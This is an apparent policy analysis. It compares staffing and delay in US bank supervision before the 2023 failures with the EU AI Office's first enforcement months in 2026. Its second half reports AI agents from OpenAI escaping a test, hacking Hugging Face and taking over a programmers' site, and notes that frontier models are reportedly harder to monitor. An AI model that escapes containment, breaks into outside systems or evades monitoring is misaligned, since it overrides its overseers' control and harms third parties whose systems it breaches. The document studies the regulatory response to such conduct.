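After the 2008 crisis, the Federal Reserve increased its supervisory staff by about half and shifted its attention to the largest banks, roughly halving the share of supervisory hours spent on smaller ones. Risk fell at large banks but rose by more at small ones, so the average bank became riskier. That average gives small and large banks equal weight, however, and the shift may still have been right if it prevented a single collapse on the scale of 2008. The AI Office would face a similar trade-off if it concentrated on the few providers with the most capable models.

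Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that if the Federal Reserve had entered the crisis in 2007 with its 2014 staffing level, bank distress during and just after the crisis would have been about 10% lower. That is a useful but modest reduction for 50% more staff. The estimate also relies on a model of how supervisors make choices, and it measures distress using ratings that the supervisors themselves assign. Earlier work by Hirtle and colleagues suggested a larger effect on a different measure. They associated 20% more supervisory hours with earnings that were 9% to 10% less volatile.

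### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank took deposits from technology start-ups and their investors. Its assets tripled from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, and it put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so depositors had good reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On 9 March 2023 they withdrew $42 billion. The next day they asked for another $100 billion, and California closed the bank.

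The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review that April. The Fed found that the banking sector's assets grew by 37% from 2016 to 2022, while the Fed's own supervisory staff shrank by 3%. Staff per dollar of assets therefore fell by about 29%, though inflation accounts for part of that.

Supervision of Silicon Valley Bank shrank faster. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) reports that about three examiners were dedicated to the bank before 2021, with others joining for particular examinations. Together they spent 7,919 hours on it in 2019 and 6,872 in 2020, as its assets passed $100 billion. In 2022 a new team spent 24,719 hours on it.

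In 2018, after Congress relaxed the law for mid-sized banks, the Federal Reserve raised the asset threshold for moving banks to its large-bank supervisors from $50 billion to $100 billion. That kept Silicon Valley Bank under less intensive supervision for at least three more years. The Fed's San Francisco office did not request 12 more staff until March 2021, after the bank had passed $100 billion, and headquarters approved them in June. By December 2022 the team had 15 of its planned 20 people. AI companies can grow even faster, so a regulator that waits to recruit until a provider reaches the top group will probably be too late.

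The examiners' instructions also focused on the wrong risk. A scheduling model recommended 4,870 hours for the bank in 2019, including 3,920 on its loans and only 50 (about 1%) on liquidity, or access to cash. The bank failed because of its liquidity risk. Officials told the inspector general that the model was built for banks with less than $10 billion. One official called its recommendations "a detrimental handcuff", although the team exceeded the recommended total.

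When Silicon Valley Bank failed, it had 31 open supervisory findings, not counting a few on consumer protection. That was about three times as many as its peers, according to American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley*. The total is a misleading measure of how well supervisors understood the danger, because at least 13 of the findings concerned computer systems, data or cybersecurity, while six concerned liquidity and only one interest-rate risk.

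| Date | What supervisors did |
|---|---|
| 2020 and 2021 | Noted weaknesses in how the bank managed interest-rate risk, but issued no finding |
| November 2021 | Issued six findings on liquidity, and considered a lower rating for governance but decided they lacked support for it |
| May 2022 | Issued findings on the board, risk management and internal audit |
| August 2022 | Downgraded the bank and planned a memorandum of understanding |
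| November 2022 | Issued a finding on the bank's interest-rate model |
| March 2023 | Still had the memorandum in draft when the bank failed |

By then, 205 days had passed since the downgrade. The draft had to go through the San Francisco office, the state regulator, and supervisors and lawyers at the Federal Reserve's headquarters. Officials also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would add anything to it.

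### Signature Bank and First Republic

Signature Bank in New York failed two days after Silicon Valley Bank, and First Republic in San Francisco followed on 1 May. The FDIC supervised both. Its reviews are useful to compare because its New York office was badly short of examiners, while most of the officials responsible for First Republic thought they had enough.

| | Signature Bank | First Republic |
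|---|---|---|
| Assets | $43 billion in 2017, $118 billion in 2021 | $99 billion in 2018, $213 billion in 2022 |
| Dedicated posts | 3 in 2017, rising to 9 in 2023 | 7, then 8 from 2020 |
| Vacancies | At least one for 60% of the time | One or two during parts of 2020 to 2022 |
| Letters to the bank after reviews | Half of 36 were late | Generally on time |
| Overall rating before the March 2023 crisis | 2 (satisfactory) | 2 (satisfactory) |

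From 2020, an average of 40% of the large-bank examiner posts in the New York region were vacant or filled by temporary staff, according to FDIC (2023). Seventeen people served on the FDIC's small team for Signature Bank in about six years. The FDIC twice advertised for someone to lead the team and found no qualified applicant, so a manager did the job in 2022 alongside other duties. Officials blamed the staffing problems on the cost of living in New York, better pay elsewhere and easier jobs at the same grade within the FDIC.

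In March 2022 the office brought in experienced staff to review how Signature's board and managers ran the bank. They found basic weaknesses that officials thought earlier teams had probably missed. The examiners discussed the results with the bank in May but did not send the formal letter until January 2023, 249 days later. Signature's reply to the most serious points was due on 9 March. The bank asked for more time, and it failed on 12 March.

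The shortage caused only part of this delay. Managers could have sent the letter at any time, but they held it back because they had not finished the previous year's report. When that report went out in December, it called the board's oversight satisfactory, but the letter that followed 41 days later said governance needed improvement. The FDIC concluded that resource shortages had been a significant factor but that regional managers were still responsible for setting priorities and escalating problems.

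At First Republic, supervisors completed every review they had planned from 2018 to 2022. They rated its management 1, the best possible score, and raised its liquidity rating to 1 for 2021, although about three quarters of its deposits were uninsured. In August 2022 they learned that its potential losses from higher interest rates far exceeded the board's limits. They learned only in November that the board had decided to do nothing. The FDIC thought the supervisors could have acted more urgently but could not say whether that would have saved the bank.

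Even a fully staffed team that finishes its reviews on time can evidently misjudge a bank, but the First Republic team may have been less well staffed than its members believed. Hours spent on the bank fell by 11% over four years while it doubled in size, and one official complained about vacancies and the shortage of large-bank examiners. Eisenbach and colleagues found that larger banks take fewer hours per dollar of assets, but that would not explain a fall in total hours.

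### Problems that examiners had already seen

Supervisors knew a great deal about Silicon Valley Bank and did not force it to change, which is the best argument against blaming staff shortages. Headquarters analysts put the bank's parent company on a watch list in June 2022. In December the San Francisco team warned senior officials that clients had withdrawn $49 billion that year. A presentation to the Federal Reserve's governors in February 2023 showed that the bank's unrealised losses had reached 110% of its capital by autumn 2022. Although the team had more than three times as many hours as in 2019, the bank still had no binding deadline.

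The Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways*, the summary of its April 2023 review, blames a supervisory approach that was "too deliberative", with staff collecting evidence until everyone agreed. Staff described pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and meet a higher standard of proof. In 2021 they told the bank to expect a memorandum on its computer systems, then dropped the memorandum because they believed policymakers would not support it. Additional examiners would have produced more evidence, but the Federal Reserve was already reluctant to act on the evidence it had.

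Staffing still mattered, because the bank's problems would have been much easier to correct earlier. Its bond holdings grew from $23 billion in 2018 to $125 billion in 2021, and interest rates began to rise in March 2022. Before then, it could have bought shorter bonds or protected itself against higher rates at a fairly low cost. But during those years the bank had about three dedicated examiners, none with enough experience of large, complex banks, and the Federal Reserve cancelled examinations because of the pandemic. By the time a bigger team had become familiar with the bank, the losses were already building up.

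The small team had rated the bank satisfactory in 2021, which also slowed the new team, because it hesitated to overturn so recent a judgement. Supervisors can therefore appear unwilling to act because they lacked capacity a year earlier.

Lack of capacity seems to explain much of what went wrong before 2022, and lack of will seems to explain most of what went wrong afterwards. Even the explanation for the earlier period is uncertain, because the small team noticed the interest-rate problem in 2020 and chose not to issue a finding. The shortage did more direct damage at Signature, where posts stood empty and inexperienced staff missed problems. The main fault at First Republic was poor judgement.

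Other explanations also have some merit. American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, criticises the Federal Reserve for blaming the 2018 law instead of inflation and its own rapid interest rate increases. Michael Barr, who led the review, became the Federal Reserve's head of supervision in July 2022, so he had an interest in stressing earlier decisions. The inspector general had less reason to do so but also found that the bank's early supervisory team had too few people and hours.

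Eisenbach and colleagues warned in 2016 that a bank's failure by itself reveals almost nothing about its supervisors, because prudent banks with good supervisors sometimes fail through bad luck. Three failures in one spring are not much better evidence. The reviews are more informative because they record what supervisors knew and when, though they were written with hindsight.

### The staff cuts of 2025 and 2026

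Less than two years after these reviews, the agencies began to shrink. The FDIC withdrew job offers to more than 200 new examiners in early 2025, under President Trump's federal hiring freeze. That April it told staff it planned to lose about 1,250 people, roughly a fifth of its workforce, including about 500 who had already agreed to resign. In October the Federal Reserve announced it would cut the supervision division at its headquarters by about 30%, from nearly 500 people to about 350, by the end of 2026. The OCC has also lost staff.

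These numbers are plans and a poor measure of how much examination banks were receiving by late 2026. The FDIC's total covers the whole agency, including people who sell the assets of failed banks. The Federal Reserve's total covers headquarters, but most of its examiners work for the 12 regional Reserve Banks. Either agency could meet its target with the teams at its largest banks intact, or with those teams weakened by the loss of experienced people, and the total would be the same.

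The FDIC's cuts were part of the administration's drive to shrink the federal workforce. Michelle Bowman, who replaced Barr as the Federal Reserve's head of supervision, presented the Fed's staff cuts as a way to remove layers of management and planned to rely on retirements and voluntary departures. The agencies were also narrowing what examiners can require a bank to fix. If examiners have less to do, an agency can lose staff without falling behind, but some weaknesses it used to pursue will go uncorrected.

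Barr, who stayed on as a governor, warned in November 2025 that the cuts would make it harder for supervisors to act quickly. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other Democrats raised similar objections. The research mostly supports them but does not provide a precise forecast. If the association that Hirtle and colleagues found held equally in reverse, a 20% cut in hours would make a bank's earnings about a tenth more volatile. That applies only if the hours fall, and the agencies could protect the riskiest banks by cutting elsewhere.

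The cuts at the Federal Reserve's headquarters could speed up some decisions. Silicon Valley Bank's memorandum spent months passing between offices, and with a smaller headquarters, fewer people might have to agree. But if every serious case still needs approval from Washington, cases will wait longer for the remaining staff to review them.

The FDIC's position is more worrying, because it was already short of people who could examine large banks. In 2023 many of its field examiners were still in training, and trainees were leaving at a high rate. The withdrawn job offers reduced the next group of trainees, who would have needed years of experience before they could lead a team at a bank like Signature. FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of Signature Bank of New York* made six recommendations after the bank failed. The inspector general still lists one as open, which calls on the agency to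 rethink how it attracts, keeps and allocates staff.

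## The EU AI Office's first months of enforcement

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. From then until early December, it sent questions to more than 30 companies and asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail. It apparently did not announce any model evaluations, orders or fines.

### Three channels for complaints

The office opened three reporting channels when its powers began, according to the European Commission. Anyone can use a complaint tool to report a breach by the provider of an AI system that the office supervises, such as a chatbot made by the company that developed its underlying model. People who work with providers can use a whistleblower tool. The third channel is for downstream providers, which build products on another company's model. The office treats all reports as confidential.

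Downstream providers could be especially useful sources. A company that runs thousands of customer service conversations a day on someone else's model may notice that failures began with a particular update. But it may not want to annoy the model's provider, because it depends on that provider. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets the procedure for evaluations and fines, requires the Commission to hear the company's views before closing any proceedings that its complaint leads to. The Commission does not seem to have published how many reports it has received through any of the three channels, so their value is still unknown.

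### The first requests for information

The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that they were titled "Simple request for information" but were harder to answer than the title suggests. The office also asked providers of models with systemic risk about their safety duties under Article 55 of the AI Act.

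Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, described the safety questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. They covered three topics:

- **Security:** how the provider protects its models, and the buildings and machines that hold them, from theft by people or by AI
- **Outside evaluation:** how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does with safety recommendations from outside the company
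- **Monitoring:** how it monitors the use of a model after release

According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen told the office's Scientific Panel in October that the security questions also covered whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

The monitoring question is the closest to post-market surveillance. But as Virkkunen described it, the question covers only how providers monitor use, so a provider could answer it fully without giving the office any findings, such as incident rates or usage figures.

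Accounts differ on who received which questions. Euractiv reported that more than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules. These were developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal requests. In *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, Borak (2026) quotes a spokesman who said that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received requests about safety, security and training. Most likely, both figures refer to the total number of companies that received requests, and only the developers of the most advanced models had to answer the safety questions.

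Some of those developers received no requests at first. Virkkunen said the Commission had already been in "very close" dialogue with certain providers, and a spokesman cited by Cornelißen said the requests went mainly to companies without such informal contact. That is a sensible way to choose which companies to ask about copyright, but an odder one for safety, because the Commission was in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, the companies behind the summer's most serious incidents.

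### Recall warnings and further questions

On 11 September, when researchers published their findings about OpenAI's agents and RubyGems, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order". He said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models", but he did not threaten to recall any particular model. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but notes that this was the first time the Commission had raised the possibility in connection with specific incidents. The Commission would not say whether OpenAI and Anthropic had received formal requests.

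On 14 October Euronews reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests for information from the AI Office. Both companies had already voluntarily handed over documents about their models' hacks of outside organisations, but the office had judged them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In a speech in Dublin the same day, Virkkunen confirmed that the office had sent requests but named no companies. The topics in the speech were the same as in August, so OpenAI and Anthropic may have been among the original recipients or received their requests later.

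By late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information. According to Uuk's summary of a report by the journalist Maximilian Henning, a Commission spokesperson said the new questions covered how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

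These questions are much more useful for overseeing models after release, because the answers should include a count of incidents and a list of changes that somebody can check. But four months after the Hugging Face hack, the office was still relying on the two companies to count their own incidents.

News reports describe all this as an investigation, which is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, but the Commission had apparently not opened the formal proceedings that can lead to a fine.

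### Why questions come before tests and orders

The Commission can skip some of the steps below, but each needs more evidence and more work than a letter does.

| Step | What the Commission has to do | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information (Article 91) | Write the questions, set a deadline and read the answers | The provider's own account |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Consult the member states' AI Board, specify the access it needs, then test the model or appoint experts | Its own evidence about the model |
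| Order (Article 93) | Establish a breach or a serious systemic risk, usually after a structured dialogue | A fix, a restriction or a recall |
| Fine (Article 101) | Prove an intentional or negligent breach, send preliminary findings and hear the provider's defence | A penalty, and a precedent for later cases |

The Act encourages the office to start with questions, because the office can evaluate a model to check a provider's compliance only if the documents it has requested are insufficient. Reviewing answers also takes little staff time. If each of 30 answers takes five person-days to read and assess, the total is 150 person-days, or less than a week's work for the whole compliance unit. METR spent almost as much time on one assessment of Anthropic. The five days are a guess, and could be far too low if a provider sends thousands of pages.

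Evaluations need engineers from the start, because the Commission's decision demanding access must specify the technical means, components and conditions, and whoever writes it has to know the provider's systems well enough to do so. The procedural rules resolve most of the doubts about what Article 92 covers. They allow the Commission to demand as much access as a provider's own employees have, including access to a model's weights, and to make the provider stop logging what the testers do. They do not mention restoring a version that the provider has withdrawn, so the office may have to argue for that separately.

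Outside experts can help, but the Commission has to assess their independence, including any contracts they have had with AI providers in at least the previous 12 months. Few evaluators are qualified, and such contracts could count against many of them. The Commission can appoint members of its Scientific Panel without a call for applications, which may be the quickest way to start.

Imposing a fine is mostly legal work. The provider has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings and can ask to see the file. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may normally read even the confidential documents, under terms the Commission must set. If the file contains another company's trade secrets, officials must also decide what to black out and deal with that company's objections. Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) shows that the Commission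 has five years to impose a fine, so it has little legal reason to hurry.

The Commission can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens proceedings, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and prima facie evidence of a breach. Officials could do this within days if they were sure that the Act applied to the incident, but whether it applies when a model escapes from a test is disputed.

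### Does the Act cover a model that escapes from a test?

The dispute is about Article 2(8), the exemption for research and testing before a model reaches the market. Constantin reports that lawyers think the exemption puts such testing outside the Act's scope.

The wording gives them considerable support. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Article 2(8) does not exempt testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as temporary testing of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, to gather data and check that it complies with the law. OpenAI did not set out to test its agents on Hugging Face, so the breakout was a laboratory test that went wrong, and the exception for real-world testing would not apply. A court might also hesitate to uphold a fine that depended on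 a generous reading of the exemption, because companies need to know in advance what they can be punished for.

The case for applying the Act before a model's release starts with Article 55, which requires providers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as its release and use. It is hard to see why legislators included development if everything before release were exempt. However, they may have meant further work on models already on sale, or wanted providers to look back at a model's development once they release it.

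A second argument is that breaking into another company's systems is not testing, whatever the engineers intended. This is appealing, but like a broader definition of deployment, it would leave engineers unable to know beforehand which rules they had to follow.

The Commission has a stronger but narrower argument. GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the hack, was already available in Europe, and OpenAI's duty to control the model's risks still applied when engineers used it in a test. This argument would not cover an escape that involved only unreleased models, for which the exemption seems more likely than not to apply.

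Virkkunen has said repeatedly that the existing law is adequate. Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026), published in June, reports the commissioner's view that the Act already covers AI agents, and The News International's *Is Europe ready for rogue AI?* (2026) reports a similar assurance about rogue agents on 9 October. These statements are convincing for agents that people in Europe can use, but they do not explain how the Act would apply to a model that nobody outside the company can use.

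The office's questions may get around the problem. Providers with models on the EU market have duties on security and risk assessment in any case, so the office can ask how they contain their tests without first deciding whether a particular escape was exempt. Asking where incidents affected the EU could also help it show a risk "at Union level", one of the grounds for an evaluation. The clearest European example is DSEwiki, the programmers' site that OpenAI's agents took over. Cornelißen places it in Graz, Austria.

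If the courts read the exemption broadly, the office would depend on companies to volunteer information about escapes by unreleased models, and could not issue orders until a release was close. Companies would also have a reason to do their riskiest work on unreleased models. If the courts read it narrowly, the office would have to oversee months of internal experiments, mostly at American companies, with a staff that may already be too small to review their public releases. Legislators could avoid both results by requiring any provider that sells models in the EU to report an escape that reaches outside systems, whether or not the model involved is on sale. The office would have some additional reports to handle but would not have to supervise every test.

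### Is a shortage of staff holding the office back?

Before the powers took effect, Chloé Touzet of SaferAI told Soares that the office should use them "actively and early". Four months later, the office had run no tests and imposed no fines, and thin staffing may not fully explain why.

The choice of companies does not show whether the office was short of staff. The office wrote to more than 30 companies, although Touzet wanted it to concentrate on a few leading laboratories. A short-staffed office might do that because standard letters take little work, and it might skip companies that had already answered informally. But an office with plenty of staff and a preference for cooperation would probably have made the same choice.

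The office's reliance on companies' own accounts is more suggestive of a shortage of engineers. Everything it is known to have done so far involves asking providers questions, and it was still asking basic ones in November. Part of this reliance predates enforcement, because until August the Commission had to wait for companies to offer access. The Decoder reported that Anthropic was harder to deal with than OpenAI. According to Pisonero Hernández, Virkkunen had told the European Parliament that access would become mandatory where necessary once the office's enforcement powers began. Public evidence does not yet show whether the office has not used that power because it has too few engineers or because it has been waiting for answers to its questions, as the Act expects when the purpose is to check compliance.

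The office was not especially slow compared with other regulators. It sent its first requests 22 days after gaining its powers. OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, and news of a formal request to the company came 85 days later, though the office may have sent it much earlier. The FDA took 16 months to start negotiating a new label for Vioxx, and the Federal Reserve had a memorandum about Silicon Valley Bank in draft for most of 205 days.

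AI companies, however, release new products faster than drug companies or banks do. The EU's cybersecurity agency was testing GPT-6 Astra within 76 days of GPT-5.6's first release to partners. An accurate answer about how OpenAI contained its models in July might therefore describe precautions that the company had since replaced.

A cooperative strategy explains the office's conduct in the first months at least as well as a lack of staff does. At the end of July, a Commission official told Soares that the office intended to maintain a "constructive dialogue" with providers. After OpenAI and Anthropic had briefed the Commission on their incidents, officials said they would see whether they needed to follow up "more formally", according to a report on Euronext. Mätzler describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. The later requests suggest that officials started with dialogue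 and became more formal when it did not produce enough.

New powers and legal caution probably mattered too. The rules on evaluations and fines took effect only on 10 August, and no court has interpreted the exemption for tests. Losing the first case could damage the office for years. The hacks happened before the Commission could fine anyone under these rules, which gives the companies another argument on appeal.

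The effect of US pressure is harder to assess. When the EU fined Google €890 million in July under a different law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies and threatened that it would pay "a very big price". Yet Fortune (2026) reported that the EU had imposed billions of euros in fines on large technology companies in the week before the AI powers began, so the threats had not stopped it from penalising them. OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies the EU has publicly pressed for more information, are both American.

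The latest questions to them became public in November, after Trump's party lost control of Congress. The *Financial Times* article that Uuk summarises says Brussels hopes a weakened Trump will make a global AI pact easier to reach. The Commission may have become bolder, but unsatisfactory answers to earlier questions would explain the timing equally well. Political pressure would be easier to see if officials had prepared an order or a fine and then shelved it, but nothing public suggests they have prepared either.

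The Digital Services Act, which the Commission also enforces, gives a rough idea of a normal pace. Its duties for the first group of very large platforms took effect in late August 2023. The Commission sent X its first formal request about seven weeks later, opened proceedings against the company that December, and fined it €120 million in December 2025. The AI Office sent questions sooner, but at the same point, a little under four months in, the Commission had already opened its case against X, the first under the Act. The difference may be partly due to evidence. Officials could see many of X's problems by using the site, but they need a provider's records to find out how a model escaped from a test. The AI Office also had an advantage, because providers' duties had applied for a year before its powers began.

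The Commission can act much faster when it has a clear case. In April 2024 it opened proceedings over a TikTok app that rewarded people for watching videos, and threatened to suspend the reward programme. TikTok suspended the programme itself two days later, and in August made a binding commitment to keep it out of the EU. A model recall therefore need not take two years if officials have the evidence and are confident of the law.

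None of this shows that the AI Office has enough staff. An office with 300 people might well have sent the same letters in the same weeks, because sending letters takes fewer staff than any other part of enforcement. The shortage should matter more when the office has to test a model or defend a decision in court. In their open letter, Pour Demain and other groups call for steps that would require such work, from evaluations to removal from the market and fines. If the companies' answers prove inadequate and the office still has not started an evaluation by mid-2027, a lack of engineers will be a more convincing explanation than it is now. If evaluations begin soon after the roughly 40 new posts bring in engineers, with no change in the law or in relations with Washington, staffing was probably part of the problem, although the office will also have had more time to learn the work.
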